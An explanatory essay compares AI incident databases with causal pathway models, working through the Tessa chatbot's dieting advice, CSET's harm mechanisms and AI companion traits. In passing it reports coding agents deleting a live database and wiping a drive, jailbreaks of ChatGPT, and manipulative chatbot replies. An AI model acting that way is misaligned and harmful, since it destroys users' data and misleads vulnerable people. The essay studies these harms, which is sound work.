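# Causal Pathway Models and Incident Databases as Ways of Understanding AI Harms

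## Two ways to record how AI causes harm

People who study harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems organise what they know in two main ways. Some collect reports of harmful events in an incident database, a structured set of records that editors or software compile, usually from news stories. Others write a causal pathway model, an explicit account of the steps by which some property of an AI system leads to harm. Some of these models attach a probability to each step. Readers can use a database to count, search and compare cases, and a pathway model to understand how harm comes about and where somebody could have intervened.

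A causal pathway model and an incident database can both record the same event. For example, in late May 2023, a chatbot on the website of the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American non-profit, gave at least two people advice on losing weight. The chatbot, named Tessa, was meant to help prevent eating disorders. NEDA took it offline within a day of seeing screenshots of the advice.

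### Tessa as a database record

The AI Incident Database (AIID), a public collection that the Responsible AI Collaborative runs, holds the event as number 545. The main entries in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 545* are these:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title | Chatbot Tessa gives unauthorized diet advice to users seeking help for eating disorders |
| Date | 29 May 2023 |
| Alleged developer | Cass (a mental-health chatbot company) |
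| Alleged deployers | NEDA and Cass |
| Allegedly harmed | People with eating disorders |
| Linked reports | 46 |
| Risk category (machine-assigned) | Lack of capability or robustness |
| Main cause, timing, intent (machine-assigned) | AI; post-deployment; unintentional |

All 46 reports concern one event. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to attach each further article, lawsuit or official response to the existing record, so that heavy press coverage does not turn one incident into many. It also explains that the database uses the word "alleged" because it holds publicly documented allegations and "does not independently adjudicate every factual claim".

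A researcher looking for chatbot failures in health care will quickly find this record, along with dozens of articles. But the record contains very little about how the harm happened. A classifier assigned the entries in the last two rows from a taxonomy of AI risks, and "AI, post-deployment, unintentional" would fit many other failures.

### Tessa as a causal pathway

The pathway begins with Tessa's original design. According to The Wall Street Journal's *How a Chatbot Went Rogue* (2023), researchers at Washington University, Stanford and other universities built Tessa as a closed system, in which a decision tree matched users' questions about body image, weight and food to answers the researchers had written. In February 2022, NEDA began offering it to website visitors at risk of an eating disorder, but not to people who already appeared to have one. Later that year Cass, which ran the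 software, added a generative AI component that could compose new text instead of only picking from stored replies.

In May 2023 news broke that NEDA was closing its telephone helpline, and many people went to the website to try the chatbot. One of them was Sharon Maxwell, an eating disorders consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder herself for years. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) recounts her conversation. She asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders, received a list that included "healthy eating habits", and asked for more detail. Tessa then advised her to lose one to two pounds a week, eat no more than 2,000 calories a day and keep a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot* (Morris, 2023) reported that a psychologist, Alexis Conason, got similar replies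 when she repeated the test.

Set out as a chain, with the standing of each link, the event looks like this:

| Step | Standing | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Cass adds a generative component to a scripted chatbot | Documented | Cass's chief executive confirms it |
| That component composes dieting advice | Inferred | A designer's reading of Maxwell's conversation |
| The advice appears in users' chats | Documented | Screenshots from two users |
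| Someone with a current eating disorder, looking for help, reads it | Inferred | The kind of visitor the website attracts |
| That person diets or puts off treatment, and grows more ill | Inferred | Clinical judgement about what such advice does |

The evidence for the second step is good but not conclusive. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist who led the team that built Tessa, reviewed Maxwell's conversation and told the television station WMAR that the bot appeared to be improvising with AI-generated text. Michiel Rauws, Cass's chief executive, told The Wall Street Journal that AI-generated answers carried disclaimers and that the weight-loss advice had come with a recommendation to consult a healthcare provider, which also suggests that the advice was AI-generated.

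NEDA at first had another explanation. Its chief executive, Liz Thompson, said in HuffPost's *The National Eating Disorders Association Disabled Its Chatbot* (2023) that Tessa had been attacked and had somehow left its approved responses, and she passed on Cass's statement that "bad actors" had tried to trick it. Some visitors may well have done so, but Maxwell and Conason used no tricks. Maxwell asked an ordinary question. YourTango's *A Woman Who Tested An Eating Disorder Helpline's AI Chatbot* (2023) reproduces Conason's prompt, in which she said she had an eating disorder and asked for help losing weight.

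A third possibility is that the stored text was partly at fault. In October 2022 Monika Ostroff, the head of another eating-disorders association, complained that Tessa had urged her to choose fruit over "unhealthy" snacks such as chips. Rauws told Michigan Public that this language was pre-scripted and had nothing to do with generative AI. Fitzsimmons-Craft denied that her team had written it. Her group had already found problems with scripted replies in *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022), which reviewed 52,129 comments from 2,409 users of the original version. When asked when she had felt best about her body, one user said it was when she was underweight and could see her bones, and the scripted reply congratulated her on recognising a moment of confidence. The team rewrote such replies and found only minor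 errors in the 26,305 lines of comments it reviewed from March 2020 onward. The scripted Tessa was therefore safer than its worst replies suggest, but it is a poor baseline for any comparison that requires a chatbot that never reinforced an eating disorder.

The parties also disagree about who could have prevented the first step in the causal chain. Rauws said that NEDA's contract covered the upgrade. Thompson said in TheWrap's *Eating Disorder Chatbot Taken Down After Giving Weight Loss Advice* that the arrangement left "zero opportunity for generative programming", and that nobody had told NEDA of the change. The database record lists Cass as developer and both organisations as deployers, which is consistent with either account.

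The last two steps have the weakest support. Both recipients whom the press named were testing the chatbot, and Cass said many other visitors that weekend were doing the same. One of the many people who used NEDA's site may have been ill and followed the advice, but no such person appears in the coverage by Michigan Public, The Wall Street Journal or HuffPost. The record's entry for the harmed party, "People with eating disorders", is therefore an inference about a group.

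### Basic terms

That gap affects how the event should be classified, because the main collections define incidents differently. The AIID defines an AI incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) requires actual harm. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm to health (including psychological harm), to critical infrastructure, to rights, or to property, communities or the environment. An event that "could plausibly lead to" such harm is an AI hazard. The OECD's monitor, AIM, applies both categories to events it detects in news articles, according to *Overview and methodology of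 the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*.

A near miss is an event that could easily have done harm but did not. Perset and Aranda classify near misses as hazards. The AIID counts them as incidents, but only if something outside the system prevented the harm. In Atherton and McGregor's example, a robot that behaves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power is a near miss, while a robot that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually is not. They classify a wrong chatbot answer that nobody relied on as an "issue" or a product error, unless concrete harm followed.

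If nobody vulnerable acted on Tessa's advice, the event was a hazard in the OECD's terms. An AIID editor following the 2026 guide would have to decide whether Maxwell's complaint interrupted a chain of events that was about to cause harm, or whether Tessa had only given a bad answer. Risk modellers use "hazard" differently, to mean a source of possible harm, such as a dangerous capability. In their sense, the generative component was the hazard from the day Cass installed it.

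Exposure is the amount of opportunity for harm, measured for example in users, conversations or miles driven. A harm rate is the number of harmful events per unit of exposure. In VentureBeat's *Eating disorder response chatbot taken offline following accusations of harm* (2023), Thompson said that 5,289 people had interacted with the chatbot, Tessa, and that even during a 600% surge in traffic "off messaging" had made up 0.1% of more than 25,000 messages, or about 25. This is a rate of bad outputs, and the organisations that counted them had reason to keep the number low. To calculate a harm rate, someone would also need to know how many of the 25 messages reached a person at risk and how many of those people came to harm.

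The reporting probability is the chance that a harmful event ends up in the database. Rauws told Michigan Public that the generative feature had also given an answer outside NEDA's guidelines earlier in 2023. NEDA notified Cass, which fixed the problem. Rauws said he could not give details. The conversations that became Incident 545 took place a few days after national news coverage of the helpline.

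A causal graph is a diagram in which each arrow means that one thing helps to cause another. A graph of the Tessa case would have arrows to "dieting advice" from the generative component, the stored text and hostile prompts. Another arrow would run from the helpline's closure to the news coverage. Two more would run from the coverage, one to the number of people asking Tessa about weight and one to the likelihood that one of them would publish a bad reply, because the coverage increased both.

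A counterfactual is what would have happened if the supposed cause had been absent or different. The AIID's editors use one when deciding whether to admit an event. They ask whether the specific harm would probably have occurred in substantially the same way without the AI system, and exclude the event if it would. If it would not, they can conclude only that the system played an important part, and Atherton and McGregor warn them not to read "implicated" as "solely responsible". The answer also depends on which alternative they consider. Without the generative Tessa, a visitor to NEDA's website might have met the scripted Tessa, no chatbot, or a volunteer on the helpline, which according to Morris had dealt with nearly 70,000 people in the previous year.

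### One case and many cases

Single-case causation concerns whether something caused a particular harm, such as whether Tessa's advice caused a particular woman's relapse. General causation concerns whether something tends to cause harm, such as whether generative chatbots on eating-disorder websites tend to make their users worse. Evidence that settles one kind of question can leave the other unanswered.

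YourTango quotes Maxwell as saying that if she had found this chatbot while she was ill, she would not have sought help, and that without help she would no longer be alive. This single-case claim is serious and comes from someone who knows the illness. But she did not use the chatbot while she was ill, so her claim can support the pathway's last two steps only as informed judgement.

One experiment tested general causation, though with the earlier software. Fitzsimmons-Craft, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention*, randomly assigned 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder to either the chatbot or a waiting list. Six months later, concerns about weight and shape had fallen more in the chatbot group, a small difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation. The odds of remaining free of a clinical eating disorder were about twice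 as high in that group (odds ratio 2.13, 95% confidence interval 1.26 to 3.59). The trial found no difference in depression or anxiety.

Because chance decided who received the chatbot, the waiting list shows roughly what would have happened without it, and the original Tessa seems to have helped on average. The trial does not show whether the upgraded Tessa did. *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* (Sharp, Torous and West, 2023) argues that nobody can assume that results for a rule-based chatbot hold for an AI one, or that results still hold after a software upgrade. The paper adds that even the original Tessa was not purely rule-based, since it used a proprietary algorithm to judge the tone of users' comments. The trial also cannot show whether Tessa harmed a particular user, because a chatbot that helps most of its users can still injure one of them. Proof of an injury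 to one user, in turn, would not establish that such chatbots do more harm than good.

### Where the two approaches come from

The databases took their model from aviation. In the United States, specialist teams investigate air accidents, and the National Transportation Safety Board keeps a detailed public record of the findings. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) say in *From Incidents to Insights* that the success of such shared records in making commercial flight safer inspired the AIID. They add that AI has no comparable body of investigators. AI databases depend mostly on journalism, and in Tessa's case the journalists depended on interested parties who blamed one another. Aviation is one of several precedents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines nine cases of incident reporting in safety-critical industries for lessons that AI regulators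 could use.

Causal pathway models come from nuclear and aerospace engineering, where it was unacceptable to learn by waiting for accidents to accumulate. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces them to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study. The study was the first large-scale use of fault tree and event tree diagrams to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure.

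A fault tree starts from one unwanted outcome and works backwards to the failures that could produce it. It joins them with AND gates, which require every failure to happen, and OR gates, which require only one. With "Tessa gives dieting advice" at the top, an OR gate could join a badly written script and a generated reply. Under the generated reply, an AND gate could join the new component and the lack of a filter to catch its mistakes.

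An event tree starts from one initiating event and works forwards, splitting at each safeguard or human action into a branch where it succeeds and a branch where it fails. If the initiating event is an AI-generated diet tip, the tree might branch on whether a filter blocks it, whether the reader is at risk, and whether a clinician or friend steps in. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of the outcome at its end.

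AI risk researchers now also use other tools, including Bayesian networks and System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Bayesian networks, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl formalised, are causal graphs with probabilities attached. STPA works back from losses to the unsafe actions and missing controls that could produce them.

### Where the two approaches part

People who favour incident databases and people who favour pathway models disagree, or at least place their trust differently, on four questions:

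- Frequency: how often does a given kind of harm occur, and is a count of reported incidents or a chain of estimated probabilities the better guide to it?
- Coverage: which harms go missing because no journalist hears of them, and which because no modeller thinks of them?
- Testing: what evidence could show that a causal claim is wrong, whether it is an arrow in a graph or the entry "AI" in a record's field for the main cause?
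- Use: what could Cass, NEDA or a health regulator have done differently with a file of similar incidents, and what with a diagram of the steps from a software upgrade to a patient's relapse?

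## The case for collecting incidents

People who collect AI incidents argue that the way to prevent harm is to study past harm. Sean McGregor, who described the design of the AIID in 2021, wanted it to stop the same failures from recurring. According to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024), the database is modelled on systems in computer security as well as aviation. In computer security, the public Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme gives each catalogued software flaw a single identifier, so that researchers and companies know they are discussing the same flaw. The AIID's incident numbers serve the same purpose for AI failures.

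### What collectors expect to learn

The people who build and run an AI system often do not know that it is doing harm. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) describes an algorithm that Arkansas used to set hours of home care for disabled people on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. Many recipients suddenly lost hours of care although their health had not changed. They complained, but neither the state agency nor the vendor found the error until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software. The algorithm mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, and had miscalculated the care of more than 19% of recipients. Hoffmann, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), concludes that preventing harm requires finding out how it happens in practice.

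Incidents can also surprise people who try to list the risks in advance. Daniel Atherton (2026), an AIID editor, noticed a cluster of failures by AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with software tools, among the 109 incidents added between February and April 2026. His *AI Incident Roundup* describes a coding agent that reportedly deleted a company's live database and its backups, and another that reportedly wiped a user's entire D: drive while trying to clear one project's temporary files. An engineer might have predicted both failures, but fewer people would have predicted that scammers would generate pictures of a family's missing dog and demand money for a vet's bill. The AIID has two such cases from Florida in the first half of 2026.

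Collecting incidents also preserves a record of failures that might otherwise be forgotten. Many appear only on a local news site, and people elsewhere never hear of them. Atherton explains in his next *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) that reports of manipulated media around an election in Kosovo led him to search the country's earlier press coverage for incidents that foreign outlets had ignored. He warns that the resulting cluster partly reflects his search and does not measure how often such incidents happen in Kosovo. But the cases are now in one place, where someone studying the next election can find them. Some failures do recur. Hoffmann counts at least eleven AIID incidents in which police wrongly arrested somebody after a faulty facial recognition match.

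### From a report to an incident record

On 9 November 2026, an autonomous bus on the first day of a passenger trial in Toyooka, Japan, swerved left to avoid a large oncoming vehicle and hit a stone wall. Nobody was hurt. The city posted a notice suspending the service, and the AI Incident Database lists the collision as Incident 1825. Atherton and McGregor set out a procedure for editors to turn such a notice into a record.

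Anyone can submit a report by entering its web address, title, author, date and full text. Editors may remove advertisements and menus, but they must not reword the source, because it is the evidence for everything else in the record.

An editor then asks five questions. Did a specific event take place? Can the editor identify an AI system? Did that system help cause the harm? Was there harm, or a credible near miss? Is the evidence good enough? The city's notice gives the time and place of the collision and describes the manoeuvre that led to it. It lists the cause as unknown and under investigation, but editors can accept an event without knowing why the system behaved as it did.

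Many submissions don't qualify as incidents. A paper showing that attackers could in theory exploit a model goes into a separate collection of "issues". A chatbot outage doesn't count, even if thousands of users complain, unless it causes more serious harm, such as interrupting emergency care. A lawyer's AI-written brief with invented citations becomes an incident once the lawyer files it with a court, but usually not if somebody catches the error in a private draft.

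When an event passes, the editor searches existing records by company, place, system and distinctive phrases. If the database already has the event, the editor adds the new report to that record. If the event is new but the same system has already caused a similar harm in a similar way, the editor can link it to the earlier event as a "variant". Otherwise the editor gives the event its own number. A coordinated campaign can have one record for the whole campaign and further records for notable episodes.

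The editor then writes a title and a neutral description of about 500 characters, dates the record to the event itself where possible, and tags the developer, deployer, harmed parties and systems. The editor pairs specific tags with general ones. For example, the robotaxi company Waymo also gets the tag "Automated driving system developers", so a researcher can look up either the company or its whole industry.

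Incident numbers had reached 1,828 by mid-November 2026, whereas Paeth and colleagues reported somewhat more than 750 incidents in 2024. The highest number is not an exact count, because editors retire a number when they merge two records of the same event.

Reviewers at the AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) repository also check entries by hand, but they use a different definition of an incident. According to *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025), AIAAIC counts "a sudden known or unknown event (or 'trigger') that becomes public" and takes the form of a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis. A public row over an AI product could meet that definition even if nobody had shown that the product injured anyone.

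### Collecting and classifying by machine

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM) uses software to collect news articles from the news service Event Registry and group those about the same event into one entry. AI then writes a summary, assigns tags and gives a reason for calling the event an incident or a hazard. In mid-September 2026, AIM held about 17,629 incidents and hazards, roughly ten times as many as the AIID. The OECD hopes the collection will eventually reveal patterns of risk that policymakers can use.

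Much of the difference in size comes from AIM's broader inclusion criteria. Eight of the seventeen newest entries on its page in mid-September were hazards. All eight concerned warnings, worries or proposals, and an AIID editor would have rejected them as incidents. One was a speech by China's minister of state security about foreign espionage, and another was the UN human rights chief's appeal for regulation. Two more, both dated 12 September, appear to cover the same news, that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI wanted to slow the development of advanced AI.

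AIM's line between hazards and incidents is also unclear in places. Researchers showed that AI assistants could exploit a flaw in voting equipment in the US state of Georgia to match voters to their ballots. AIM classed this as an incident, on the ground that the harm "is realized as the vulnerability has been demonstrated and can be exploited". Unless the researchers exposed real voters' choices, it would be a hazard under the OECD's own definition.

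AIM does have speed and reach. The same seventeen entries included deepfake videos of a politician in Bosnia and an influencer in Mexico that had made the news within the previous two days. In the spring of 2026, Atherton was still adding Balkan deepfakes from 2023 and 2024 to the AIID, after searching the region's news sites himself.

The AI Incident Tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) uses a large language model to classify incident records that AIID editors have already approved. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) introduced the tool as a proof of concept. It now covers 1,600 incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, and labels each by attributes including type of risk, cause and severity. The model tagged about half of the incidents as intentional and only 2% as arising before deployment. The largest group in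 the initiative's results is harm by malicious actors, mostly fraud, scams and targeted manipulation.

The accuracy of these labels depends on the model's judgement, which the MIT AI Risk Initiative tested in a small pilot described in its *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026). Two expert reviewers independently classified ten incidents, then resolved their disagreements to produce reference answers. Eight language models classified the same incidents. After the team clarified its instructions, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, matched the reference answers on all five sets of categories at least as closely as the two experts had matched each other.

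That standard was fairly low. The experts' agreement on the severity of harm scored 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The team also got the clarifications from Claude Opus 4.6 itself, by asking it to read the models' reasoning on the same ten incidents and propose changes. The final result therefore needs confirming on new incidents.

The models did best at classifying causes, which meant identifying what kind of actor caused the harm, whether it was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment, as in the last row of Tessa's record. But the team scored causes by simple matching, with no correction for chance. If nearly every incident arises after deployment, a model can score well on timing by always answering "after deployment".

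### Recording what went wrong inside the system

To prevent another failure, an engineer needs to know more than that an AI system accidentally caused the last one. Nikiforos Pittaras and McGregor designed the Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF) taxonomy to supply some of that detail. As Paeth and colleagues describe it, an annotator records what the system was for, which techniques it used, and which technical faults led to the harm. The annotator marks each entry as known or potential, copies the passage that supports it, and explains the reasoning. Other experts can later upgrade a potential cause to a known one, or downgrade it.

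For Tessa, an annotator could enter text generation as a known method, because Cass's chief executive confirmed that the company had added it. The annotator could enter a weak or missing output filter only as a potential failure, since that explanation is an informed guess. Someone counting failures across the database could then include such guesses or leave them out.

In 2024 the AIID had GMF annotations for 188 incidents, about a quarter of its records. The taxonomy also fits only some kinds of harm. When a fraudster clones a voice and the software works as intended, the annotator has no technical fault to enter. If half of all recorded incidents are intentional, as the MIT tracker's labels suggest, GMF annotators may have little to explain in a large part of the database.

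Other difficulties arise earlier, when editors decide what counts as a single incident. Paeth and colleagues reviewed the AIID's roughly 750 incidents for cases that did not fit its methods well, and several of the problems they found have no clean solution.

Some harms have no clear beginning or end. Dutch authorities wrongly accused families of childcare benefits fraud, in part because of a discriminatory algorithm. Nobody can say exactly when the algorithm began to influence decisions. The damage went on long after the accusations, as families struggled with debts and many children went into foster care. An editor could treat this as one incident or as one for each family.

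Repeated failures cause a similar problem. A translation program can make the same sexist error for many users, and a driver-assistance system can fail in the same way on many roads. The "variant" label links such cases if reporters describe them separately, but reporters often don't. In September 2026 prosecutors in Taipei indicted 57 people over a romance scam that allegedly used AI voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 people. The AIID has one record for that scam, just as it has one for the bus that hit a wall in Toyooka.

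Other harms affect society at large. In Incident 348, YouTube's recommendation algorithm reportedly showed election-fraud content disproportionately to users who already doubted the result. It is hard to identify a person this injured, but the editors include such cases because they think damage to public debate is itself a harm. They admit these incidents are perhaps the hardest to compare with others.

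Finally, editors often lack basic facts. Journalists seldom know which version of a model was running or how its operator had configured it. Companies know more, but even a law that forced them to report would leave gaps, because they may not have kept adequate logs and customers may have altered the system.

Paeth and colleagues list causation among the things editors may never be able to establish, because they cannot observe what would have happened without the AI system. This seems too pessimistic for simple cases. If the Toyooka bus had not steered left, it would not have hit that wall, though it might have hit the oncoming vehicle. The Dutch case is much harder, since officials might have accused some of the same families without an algorithm. Paeth and colleagues advise recording such doubts and continuing to investigate, as people in aviation and computer security do.

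### CSET's six mechanisms

Hoffmann's study is the most ambitious attempt to learn from the AIID how harm comes about. It builds on a framework that CSET researchers had already used to annotate more than 200 incidents. The central idea is the "chain of harm", the series of events between an AI system's deployment and the harmful outcome. For a case to count as AI harm, there has to be a direct link between the system's behaviour and the harm. Hoffmann looked for patterns that recurred in these chains and arrived at six mechanisms. In three of them somebody intends harm:

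- Harm by design occurs when developers build a system for a harmful purpose. The AIID has dozens of incidents involving software that produces fake nude or pornographic images of real people, most of them women and girls.
- AI misuse occurs when users turn a system to harmful ends that its developer did not intend. Antisemitic groups labelled pictures of portable ovens "Jewish baby stroller". No such product exists, so Google's image search had nothing else to match to the phrase and put the ovens at the top.
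- Attacks on AI systems exploit weaknesses in the system itself. Soon after ChatGPT's release, users wrote prompts that got around its safeguards and obtained instructions for committing crimes. Most other attacks in the database are experiments by security researchers.

In the other three, nobody does:

- AI failures include errors, malfunctions, declining performance and bias. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict reoffending. It had wrongly labelled black defendants as high risk almost twice as often as white defendants.
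- Failures of human oversight occur when people who should catch a system's mistakes let them through. A testing company used voice recognition to find people who had sent someone else to take an English test required for British visas. Over three years the software flagged 97% of recordings as suspicious. Two employees had to agree before the company invalidated a result, yet they invalidated more than half of the flagged tests. The British government cancelled the visas of those test-takers and began deporting people.
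- Integration harm comes from putting a working system in the wrong setting. Chicago's police adopted ShotSpotter, which listens for gunfire. A later evaluation found that it led to about 70 dispatches a day, twice the earlier number. Officers then reached emergency callers more slowly and were less likely to arrest a suspect.

CSET had not chosen the original incidents at random, and the database had grown by more than half since the work began in 2023. Hoffmann therefore took a random sample of 200 incidents and sorted them by mechanism. AI failure was the most common by far, at 89 cases. In another 48, it was unclear from the available information whether somebody had built a harmful system or misused an ordinary one. The totals add up to more than 200 because one incident can involve several mechanisms.

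Hoffmann reports that most of the sampled incidents arose from unintentional mechanisms, whereas the MIT tracker's model labelled about half of the incidents in its larger set intentional. The samples differ, and so do the rules for classifying intent. When Hoffmann could not tell whether a developer or deployer had meant to do harm, she assumed they had not. Her unintentional category therefore includes incidents caused by negligence or recklessness, as well as those the developer or deployer could not have foreseen.

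The random sample mainly tests how well the six headings sort a fresh set of cases, and Hoffmann concludes that they cover the routes to harm found in the database. The sample cannot show that the chosen mechanism produced the harm in any particular case, or that removing it would have prevented the harm. The most common heading, "AI failure", is also the least informative. It covers a biased risk score, a chatbot that threatens its users and a car that misreads the road, which have little in common except that the system did something wrong.

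The individual cases provide more causal knowledge. The visa case shows that a rule requiring two people to agree can fail even when the software's fault should be obvious because it flags almost everybody. One well-documented case is enough to prove that this can happen, but not to estimate how often reviewers fail in this way or to tell whether better training would have helped.

The best causal evidence often comes from work that others did before an editor wrote the record. A lawsuit exposed the faulty calculations in Arkansas, and evaluators in Chicago compared policing before and after the new system arrived. A database can collect such findings and make them easy to search, but most incidents have no lawsuit or evaluation behind them. Filing a thinly reported case under the same heading as others does not make it better understood.

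The headings can still help people ask better questions. Hoffmann suggests that companies could start from them when mapping possible routes to harm, which the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks them to do. She also draws policy conclusions, including that each mechanism needs its own countermeasures and that a model's capability is a weak predictor of the harm it does.

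### Who gets hurt by generative AI, and how

Li and colleagues asked more specific questions about a narrower set of cases. They combined the AIID and AIAAIC and picked out by hand every incident in which generative AI was at fault, 499 in all. They left out AIM because it collects incidents automatically and defines them more broadly. For each case they recorded the kind of output, who suffered what harm, and which failures contributed. Two researchers trained together on a tenth of the cases, coded the rest separately, and resolved every disagreement through discussion.

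The failures fall into four groups according to the stage at which they arise. One incident can appear in several groups:

| Stage | Incidents | Most common failure |
|---|---|---|
| Use | 301 | Malicious use (198) |
| Development and evaluation | 118 | Hallucination, in which a system presents false information as fact (56) |
| Design | 112 | Problematic collection and use of data (86) |
| Release | 9 | Failure to anticipate a plausible use (6) |

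Malicious use contributed to about 40% of the incidents, many of which involved deepfakes used for fraud, defamation, political deception or sexual abuse. Most of the people harmed had not used the system. The most common harm was to a person's autonomy, which included impersonation, and all but one of these cases harmed people or organisations other than the user. Hallucination was the most common source of harm to users. Li and colleagues see an accountability problem here, because the people who choose to use generative AI get most of the benefit while others bear much of the harm.

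Velázquez and colleagues had earlier analyzed 639 AI incidents of all kinds and found nearly the reverse. Most incidents harmed the person using the system, and most were not malicious. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to generative AI. That is plausible, given how many of their cases involve deepfakes, but the methods also differed. Velázquez and colleagues used language models to classify incidents, while Li and colleagues classified them by hand.

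Some of the 499 entries also rest on assumptions, because the researchers coded the worst case where a report did not establish whether anyone was harmed. For example, when a chatbot persuaded a user to have a dog put down, they assumed that the decision was wrong and that the owner suffered greatly. The study is therefore a better guide to the kinds of harm generative AI can do than to how much harm it has done.

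The researchers acknowledge that they often could not infer that a failure had caused the harm listed beside it. They could infer this more confidently for false citations in court. This harm requires both a model to invent a case and a lawyer to file it without checking, so the two steps belong under an AND gate in a fault tree.

The study also gives a rough measure of how much incidents can add to existing theory. Li and colleagues started with harms and failures that other researchers had described. Of the 41 harms in their final list, only one was missing from the earlier work they reviewed. This was the flooding of places meant for human work, as when magazines closed their online submissions because AI-written stories had overwhelmed the editors. Earlier researchers had foreseen almost every kind of harm, but had done less well at foreseeing how it would come about. The main list of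 failures that Li and colleagues started from dealt with engineering faults, so they had to add categories for what people do with a system. Those categories covered 301 of the 499 incidents.

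## The case for mapping causal pathways

People build causal pathway models to work out how an AI system could cause harm before it does. An incident database is little help with harms that have never happened. For example, it has no record of anyone starting a pandemic with an AI design tool, and a government that waited for one would act too late. A pathway model can set out the steps such a person would have to take, and therefore where others could stop them. Writing down the steps also forces modellers to replace vague claims, such as "AI companions are bad for people", with ones that can be tested, such as "users feel responsible for a companion that never lets the relationship end".

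### Causes, traits and harms of AI companions

Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) drew a causal graph of this kind in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*. The nine researchers come from fields including computer science, psychology, law and English. They count any AI system that gives a person companionship as a companion, even if its designers meant it for something else.

The graph's left column lists eight common causes, such as commercial incentives, short design cycles and training a system to maximise engagement. The middle column lists the companion's traits, meaning its lasting characteristics, and the right column lists eleven harms, including reduced autonomy, deception and death. Arrows run from causes to traits and from traits to harms, and each arrow represents a hypothesis.

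The researchers analyse four traits in detail:

| Trait | Example they give | Some of the harms they propose |
|---|---|---|
| Absence of natural endpoints for relationships | Users of the companion app Replika feel guilty about deleting or neglecting their companions | Reduced autonomy, weaker human relationships |
| Vulnerability to product sunsetting (the maker ends support) | Owners in Japan held mourning ceremonies after repairs ended for Sony's AIBO robot dogs | Grief, money and effort spent trying to save the companion |
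| High attachment anxiety | Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a married reporter that he was not happily married | Isolation from other people |
| Propensity to engender protectiveness | A Google engineer lost his job after campaigning for the rights of the chatbot LaMDA | Distress, conflict, premature removal of safety limits |

The paper briefly discusses fourteen more traits. One is sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. Another is copyability, which could let a blackmailer torment a copy of someone's companion. A third is difficulty dealing with several people at once, which gives users a reason to be alone.

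Some of these harms have happened and others are conjecture. For example, the researchers describe an "empathic shutdown problem", in which people refuse to switch off an AI companion even though they believe it is dangerous. This may never have happened. But the graph breaks the worry into smaller claims, and one of them already has some support. In an experiment the paper cites, people left a small robot switched on more often if it had fearfully objected to being turned off. A catastrophe would require much more than this, but a critic can now say which of the remaining steps seems implausible.

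### What counts as harm

Knox and colleagues identify harms by comparing the actual world with one where the AI companion does not exist and another where its makers designed it more responsibly. The companion has harmed people if they are worse off overall than they would have been in either counterfactual world.

The second comparison matters a great deal for AI relationships that have no ending. Human relationships end through death, distance and quarrels, which cause plenty of suffering, and the researchers admit that it is unclear whether an endless AI relationship is any worse. Their argument instead relies on comparing it with a better AI companion, which might become more independent over time and encourage less attachment, or whose story might reach a conclusion.

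This test is sensible for a designer, who can often change one trait and keep the rest of the product. But products fail it rather easily when it is used to judge whether they harm people, because someone can nearly always imagine a better version. A lonely man might be happier with his AI companion than without it and still count as harmed if a better design would have spared him some guilt. The researchers say that merely failing to benefit someone is not harm, but that distinction is hard to maintain when the standard of comparison is an improved product.

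### One path in full

These are the arrows that Knox and colleagues propose for the absence of natural endpoints:

| From | To | What the arrow means |
|---|---|---|
| Digital nature of the companion | No natural endpoint | Software does not age or die, so the companion can last indefinitely |
| Commercial incentives | No natural endpoint | A company that profits from keeping its users has a reason not to build in an ending |
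| Short design cycles | No natural endpoint | Designers don't test the late stages of a relationship, so they don't see that users need a way out |
| Design for users' immediate wishes | No natural endpoint | Users get the endless relationship they want now, even if they wish they didn't want it |
| Lack of established norms | No natural endpoint | Nobody expects or requires companies to provide a healthy way to stop |
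| No natural endpoint | Reduced autonomy | Users cannot let go of their commitment to the companion's supposed well-being |
| No natural endpoint | Less contact with the physical world, weaker human relationships, less influence from other people | Guilt and a sense of duty towards the companion gradually isolate users |
| No natural endpoint | Reduced resources | Users keep spending time, energy and subscription fees |
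| The first two groups of harms | Reduced emotional well-being | Loss of autonomy and isolation make users unhappy |

One path through the graph might start with a company that wants to keep its subscribers and so gives its AI companion no ending. A user comes to feel that the companion depends on her, arranges her life around it, and becomes unhappy. Each of these causal links could be wrong. The company might have left out an ending because nobody thought of one, or the user might enjoy the arrangement.

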